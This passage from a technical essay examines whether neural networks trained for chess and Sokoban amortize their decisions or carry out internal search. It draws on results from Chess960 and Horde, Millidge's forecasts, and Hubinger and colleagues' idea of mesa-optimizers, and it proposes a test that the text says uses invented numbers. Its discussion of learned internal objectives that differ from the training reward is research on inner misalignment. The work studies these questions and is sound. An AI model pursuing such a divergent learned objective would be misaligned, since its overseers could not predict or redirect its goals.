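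They tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed and on several others. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the rules stay the same. In an extreme set, White had two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone king. The network could choose illegal moves. The table gives the percentage of positions in which its move was legal, was Stockfish's first choice, or was among Stockfish's top ten.

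| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Rooks and many knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

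The network learned the rules well enough to apply them beyond its training data. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, each time by moving a pinned piece and exposing its king to check.

The fall in agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret because agreement counts a nearly equal move and a blunder as the same error. It therefore overstates the loss in starting positions, which usually offer several good moves. In a puzzle, any move other than the best one is much worse, so disagreement is a real error. Between the familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, agreement fell by less than three points, and the share of puzzles the network solved from beginning to end fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

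The high top-ten figure for Chess960 can make the network look better than it is. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and neither the network nor Stockfish often plays the eight that move a pawn one square. A random choice among the other 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is little better than chance. Its top-three figure of 52.2% is much better than the 25% expected by chance.

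In the paper's list of opening moves, the network advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 28%. If the network had played each move just as often but without regard to the position, it would have matched Stockfish's first choice about 12% of the time. It actually matched 22.7% of the time, so it did respond to the arrangement of the pieces, though much less than Stockfish did.

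With extra queens or many knights, more than half of the network's moves fell outside Stockfish's top ten. On the extreme boards, the network may have done no better than chance, since a random choice among 70 legal moves would reach the top ten 14% of the time, about as often as the network did. These results don't establish a large amortization gap, because White is so far ahead in these positions that many moves may still win, perhaps dozens when White has three queens.

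### Full games of Chess960

Complete games avoid this problem, because the network loses no points for a harmless disagreement. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments in which their network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. For Chess960, a full-strength Stockfish first played ten moves for each side, so the games began from developed positions.

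The network finished third of six players in standard chess, with 61% of the points, and fifth in Chess960, with 36%. Both games have the same aim, so the lower score in Chess960 reflects a larger amortization gap on unfamiliar positions.

The network's Lichess ratings, 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in fast games of standard chess, seem to conflict with the tournament results. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose strength in Chess960 because they depend on memorized openings. However, the tournaments are better evidence because the same five engines played in both, while the opponents on Lichess were not comparable. Their average rating was 2041 in Chess960, where humans played 57% of the games, and 1572 in standard chess, where humans played 14%.

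### Horde and a change of aim

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but to win, Black has to capture everything White has.

The network finished last with 15% of the points. According to the paper's text, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but the second number appears to be a mistake. The results table shows 205 losses and no draws as Black, which leaves 45 wins. That makes 76 wins across both colours, which agrees with the score of 15%.

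Mészáros and colleagues observe that the network did better as Black, which has a new aim, than as White, which has the pawns and the old aim. But every player in the tournament did better as Black, which has an advantage in Horde. The weakest engine won 40 games as White and 93 as Black, a much bigger difference than the network's 31 and 45. The result is therefore not evidence that the network had adapted to Black's aim.

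Horde is useful mainly because the network's games as White can be compared with its games as Black. As White, it faces unfamiliar positions with the usual aim, and it won only 12% of those games. Its 18% as Black therefore can't be attributed with confidence to the new aim, since either the unfamiliar positions or the unfamiliar aim could produce such a score.

The earlier test for competent pursuit of an old goal, which scores the same behaviour under both objectives, doesn't work here either. White has no king in Horde, so Black can't win under the old objective of checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues say the network learned that capturing is advantageous, but it had no training on Horde, and capturing also helps to win ordinary chess, so its captures fit both objectives. Including a random player in the tournament would at least have shown how much general skill remained.

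Testing the effect of a changed objective alone requires positions that are familiar to the network. The variant King of the Hill, for example, starts from the normal chess position but lets a player win by moving the king to one of the four central squares. If the network played sound ordinary chess in this variant but ignored the opponent's approaching king, its losses would come from the mismatch between the objective it learned and the variant's objective.

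### Stockfish's built-in aim

Mészáros and colleagues explain that standard Stockfish couldn't serve as the opponent in Horde because it plays for checkmate, which is not Black's aim. They instead used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with built-in support for chess variants. Standard Stockfish searches far more deeply than any of the networks in this section, but its aim is part of the program, so it can't be given a different one.

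Changing the rule for winning would not be enough. Black needs at least 36 captures, so a search from the starting position would have to look at least 36 Black moves ahead to find a win for Black. A shorter search would depend on estimated values for the positions where it stops, and Stockfish's estimates come from a network trained for standard chess. The robot in the corridor had the same problem because it searched with the new reward but kept the old values at the leaves.

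Fairy-Stockfish can play Horde because its programmers supplied the rules in advance, and a user can switch it only between the variants it supports. Leela's search has the same limitation as Stockfish's. Its 400 simulations rely on a value network that predicts the results of standard games, so a new aim would require retraining the network as well as changing the rule for winning.

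## Whether the gap can reveal search inside a network

A chess network that returns a move in one pass may have learned an internal procedure that tries out continuations and compares them, even though it looks like an amortized map from the outside. Such a network could respond to a new problem in ways that its past behaviour doesn't suggest. Researchers calculate the amortization gap, and the regret under a new objective, from a system's outputs alone, and two very different procedures can produce the same outputs.

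### Millidge's argument

In his essay on direct and amortized optimization, Beren Millidge argues that the two kinds of system behave differently in new situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before. It is limited mainly by the time it takes to search an exponentially growing tree of possibilities. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortized player has to see millions of games. Millidge doubts that networks can generalize arbitrarily far, so he expects an amortized system's behaviour in new situations to stay close to its past behaviour.

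In his view, extra computation makes an amortized system fit its training data more closely. If dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, a closer fit should make the system safer. For the same reason, he argues, asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 would not produce the knowledge of 2100, because a model that fits today's text more closely only better predicts what people today would write under that title.

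Millidge expects improvement to follow scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a network's error to its size, data and training computation. He infers that developers could in principle work out how an amortized system would behave in new situations before releasing it, and that sudden jumps in ability are less likely. The safety of a direct optimizer depends almost entirely on its objective. Designers of an amortized system can also influence its behaviour through the training data, and the main remaining danger is misgeneralization. He thinks the first generally capable systems will probably be mostly amortized with some direct optimization, but he is highly uncertain.

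An agent can behave much as it did in training and still fail. The CoinRun agents ran to the right in the test levels, as they had in training, and missed the coin. Behaviour can also depart from training. Mishra and colleagues' network returned distributions far narrower than any correct answer in its training data, on datasets that were only moderately unusual.

Scaling laws don't settle the matter either, because a curve fitted to familiar data predicts only the error on more data of the same kind. For example, the earlier maps w(x − 1/6) and |w|(x − 1/6) differ only when w is negative, so no amount of data with positive w would distinguish them.

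### Optimizers that training might produce

Another reply is that training could produce a direct optimizer inside the amortized map. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a network a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. Training selects a network because it behaves well by the training objective. The network's own search could use a different objective, as long as the two favour the same behaviour in training. (Learned optimizers such as Celo2 are a different case, because their developers trained them to optimize.)

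If a network contains such a search, Millidge's forecast doesn't apply to it. He says so in a postscript, where he suggests that architecture is the main obstacle to such a search. A search needs many repeated steps and a way to branch, while most current networks send their input through a fixed number of layers without loops. He thinks a powerful search would be hard to implement within one pass. A search across several passes might be easier, because a language model's later passes can read the text it has already written and use it to continue a computation.

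One commenter on the essay replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, and that the range of possible networks without loops is very large. Another doubted that behaviour that looks goal-directed is evidence of search, since a network trained on enough data might have learned heuristics that produce it.

A small example supports both comments. For the objective (y − wx²)², suppose a network computes wx², starts from y = 0, and has three identical layers that each move y halfway to wx². Each layer performs one gradient step of size 1/4, and the output is (7/8)wx². A second network might have learned to multiply wx² by 7/8 directly. The two networks have identical outputs, and therefore the same gap of w²x⁴/64, for every x and w, so neither measure can show that only the first contains an iterative optimizer. Running the first network's repeated layer once more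 cuts its gap to a quarter, but the second network has no such layer to run.

### What regret leaves open

A planner is retargetable if it plans well for a new objective when only the representation of the objective changes. Regret under new objectives measures this directly, but a planner can be retargetable without searching, and vice versa.

| | Low regret under the new objective | High regret under the new objective |
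|---|---|---|
| Searches at run time | Corridor robot with two-step search and the new reward | Corridor robot with one-step search and old leaf values |
| Does not search | Exact forward-backward planner with a new z | The courier firm's original network |

Low regret on one new objective could also be luck, since the best routes for time and for fuel sometimes coincide. Testing many objectives that conflict with the old one rules out luck, but training on many goals could still have taught the network a general rule, such as the map w(x − 1/6), that it applies without any search.

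High regret has several explanations too. The system may search for the wrong thing, as standard Stockfish would if it played Black in Horde. It may search too briefly to reach the new reward, or it may not recognize the new objective in its input. Researchers have started to look inside networks to tell these cases apart.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a network for Sokoban that learns by reinforcement without a world model. Later researchers studied a version that runs its three layers three times for each move and keeps a memory between moves. It therefore has the loops that Millidge considered important for search.

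Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million weights and used probes to look for its plans. A probe is a simple formula that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activations, in this case the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

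A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probe gave a different direction. The network's next action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and required at least one to work without trapping the box.

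Researchers gave the network extra computation by showing it the opening position several times before it could move. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan the probe read became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The trained network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the circles at the start of levels. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute.

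The network transferred to larger puzzles only to a limited extent. Its final layers accept only the 10-by-10 grids used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small readout that works at any size. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that fit the original size (45%) and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions (13%). The readout chose the right action only 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so it may account for some of the failures. In zigzag corridors, the network solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it was given.

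Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence that the network has a plan, but they didn't find a stored value for each alternative. The number of thinking steps the network needed on a level was also unrelated to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

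Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) were more willing to speak of search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They tested the third condition on levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the routes were for the player and 200 where they were for a box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. Edits to the third layer made the network take the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

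The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples in which the network begins one route, runs into an obstacle and switches to another. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. During training, thinking steps began to help the network reliably only once probes could read its plans well.

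### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this procedure in the weights of the 2024 network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned movements. For example, a high number on a square of a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

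The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. At each pass, learned weights copy the marks one square further, forward from a box or backward from a target, with a bias toward straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the last part of a blocked route and allows an alternative to form. Where two directions are marked on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

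When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also made the negative numbers at obstacles positive in cases where a plan had just weakened sharply. In channels that hold long-term plans, this kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening 85.1% of the time.

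The network fails on larger zigzags because marks fade as a path gets longer, and it had learned weights just strong enough for small grids. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 raised the largest solvable zigzag from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

The mechanism also shows how the network's internal preferences differ from its reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but the strength of a marked path doesn't depend on its length. The network usually chooses shorter paths because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers removed this advantage by starting the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. When the longer route was instead three squares from completion, it chose the shorter one.

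Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its learned objective differs harmlessly from the training reward. The case for an internal planning procedure is strong, especially since they found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random seeds. It is less clear whether this procedure meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Routes compete, but the winner may just be the one that connected first, and the strength of a mark is only loosely a score. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the network determines when to switch from one box to another.

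If the step penalty rose from 0.1 to 1, the six extra squares in the test with two partly built routes would reduce the reward by 6 instead of 0.6. The network would still make the same choice, because its input doesn't include the penalty. It can plan for targets in new places because the image shows where they are, but its preferences among routes are in its weights. It appears to plan with an internal search-like procedure and a fixed objective.

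### Look-ahead in Leela

The DRC has loops, so studying it doesn't resolve Millidge's doubt about a single pass through fixed layers. Leela's policy network is a better test, because each position goes through its 15 layers once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examined about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. The best line in each puzzle is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply as the second.

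For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move. They ran the network on both positions, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If this disrupted the choice of move, the square held information that the network needed. They measured the effect as the fall in the correct move's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

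Disrupting the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Disrupting the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

The network also has a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network contains about 1.5 million numbers similar to those in this component, and setting just one of the component's numbers to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

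These results show that a network without loops can use information about future moves. They concern one line of play in selected puzzles, so they don't show whether the network compares alternatives or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

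A network can look ahead internally without its output reflecting the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied Leela's final output step to its intermediate layers. It found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the full network played another. The earlier tests still found look-ahead in these positions. The later layers seemed to favour safer moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

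Leela's training objective would not have favoured the safer moves. The policy network learns to match how often a search visits each move, and when the researchers ran that search on the failed puzzles, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move on average. The errors are therefore part of the amortization gap on the network's objective. Even the network's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. A network can therefore have a large gap even when its look-ahead has found the answer.

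None of these Sokoban and Leela studies, in its main experiments, scored an unchanged network under a new objective. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest when they reduced the penalty for waiting, but they trained a new network for each penalty. With the lower penalty, the network waited more often instead of walking in circles. The internal evidence therefore shows that planning procedures exist, but not whether anyone could redirect them.

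### A crossed test

A more informative experiment would vary the contexts and the objective separately. Suppose the courier firm has a recurrent network, so a programmer can run its middle layers several times before reading the route. The cost of a route is

minutes + price × litres,

where the price of fuel, in minutes per litre, is part of the input. In training the price was always between 1 and 2, and the new objective sets it at 20. The old contexts are address lists from the firm's own town, and the new ones come from a neighbouring town. The experiment covers all four combinations of old and new lists with old and new prices, at 1, 4 and 16 passes.

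To make the four combinations comparable, the researcher can score routes on a scale where a random order of stops gets 0 and a strong reference solver gets 100. The numbers from here on are invented. If the objective being minimized averages 280 for random routes, 180 for the solver and 210 for the network, the network's regret is 30, compared with 100 for random routes, so its score is 70.

The researcher also retrains a copy of the network at the new price, to find out how hard the new objective is for a network of this design. If the copy also does badly, the original's low score says little about whether its objective is fixed. Suppose that each retrained copy scores within two points of what its original scored at the old price, for the same lists and number of passes. Four networks might then give these results, with scores for 1, 4 and 16 passes in that order:

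| Network | Own town, old price | New town, old price | Own town, new price | New town, new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 92, 92 | 70, 70, 70 | 31, 31, 31 | 30, 30, 30 |
| B | 92, 92, 92 | 70, 70, 70 | 89, 89, 89 | 66, 66, 66 |
| C | 75, 88, 95 | 58, 78, 90 | 70, 86, 94 | 54, 76, 89 |
| D | 75, 88, 95 | 58, 78, 90 | 38, 33, 30 | 34, 28, 24 |

Network A behaves as expected for a map whose objective is fixed in the weights. It loses 22 points in the new town and about 61 when the price changes, and extra passes make no difference. Network B adapts to the new price almost as well as a retrained copy would, but it gains nothing from extra passes. This is evidence that B learned a rule for using the price, but it doesn't exclude a search that finishes within the first pass, as Leela's look-ahead does.

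Network C improves with extra passes in all four columns, and most of all in the unfamiliar town. This is evidence that it runs a procedure at run time that uses the price it receives. A search that compares complete plans could give these scores, but so could a learned rule that repeatedly improves a single plan, like the one in RP1.

Network D also improves with more computation at the old price but gets worse at the new one. This is evidence that it runs a procedure at run time that still optimizes the old objective. The researcher could check this by scoring the best routes for the old price at the new price. If they score 28 in the firm's own town and 22 in the new town, network D's scores are approaching those values as it computes longer. Its routes from the new-price test should also keep improving when scored at the old price. If they get worse at both prices, the network more likely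 became unstable from running more passes than in training, as LePlanner's controller did after its fifth refinement.

Without results for several numbers of passes, networks A and D would be hard to distinguish at the new price, since both score about 30 in the firm's own town after 16 passes. Without results from the new town, B and C would differ by only a few points after 16 passes. Measuring small differences also requires many test problems. If scores on individual lists have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages over separate sets of 100 lists has a standard error of 2.8 points, about the size of network D's fall from 33 to 30. With 1,000 lists in each set, the standard error is 0.9.

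Researchers can't run this test on the published Sokoban network because its input doesn't include the reward. They could train a version that receives the step penalty as an input, then raise the penalty beyond its training range. Reading the path channels while the network computes would show whether the new penalty changes which route the network selects, or whether it still selects the one that connects first.
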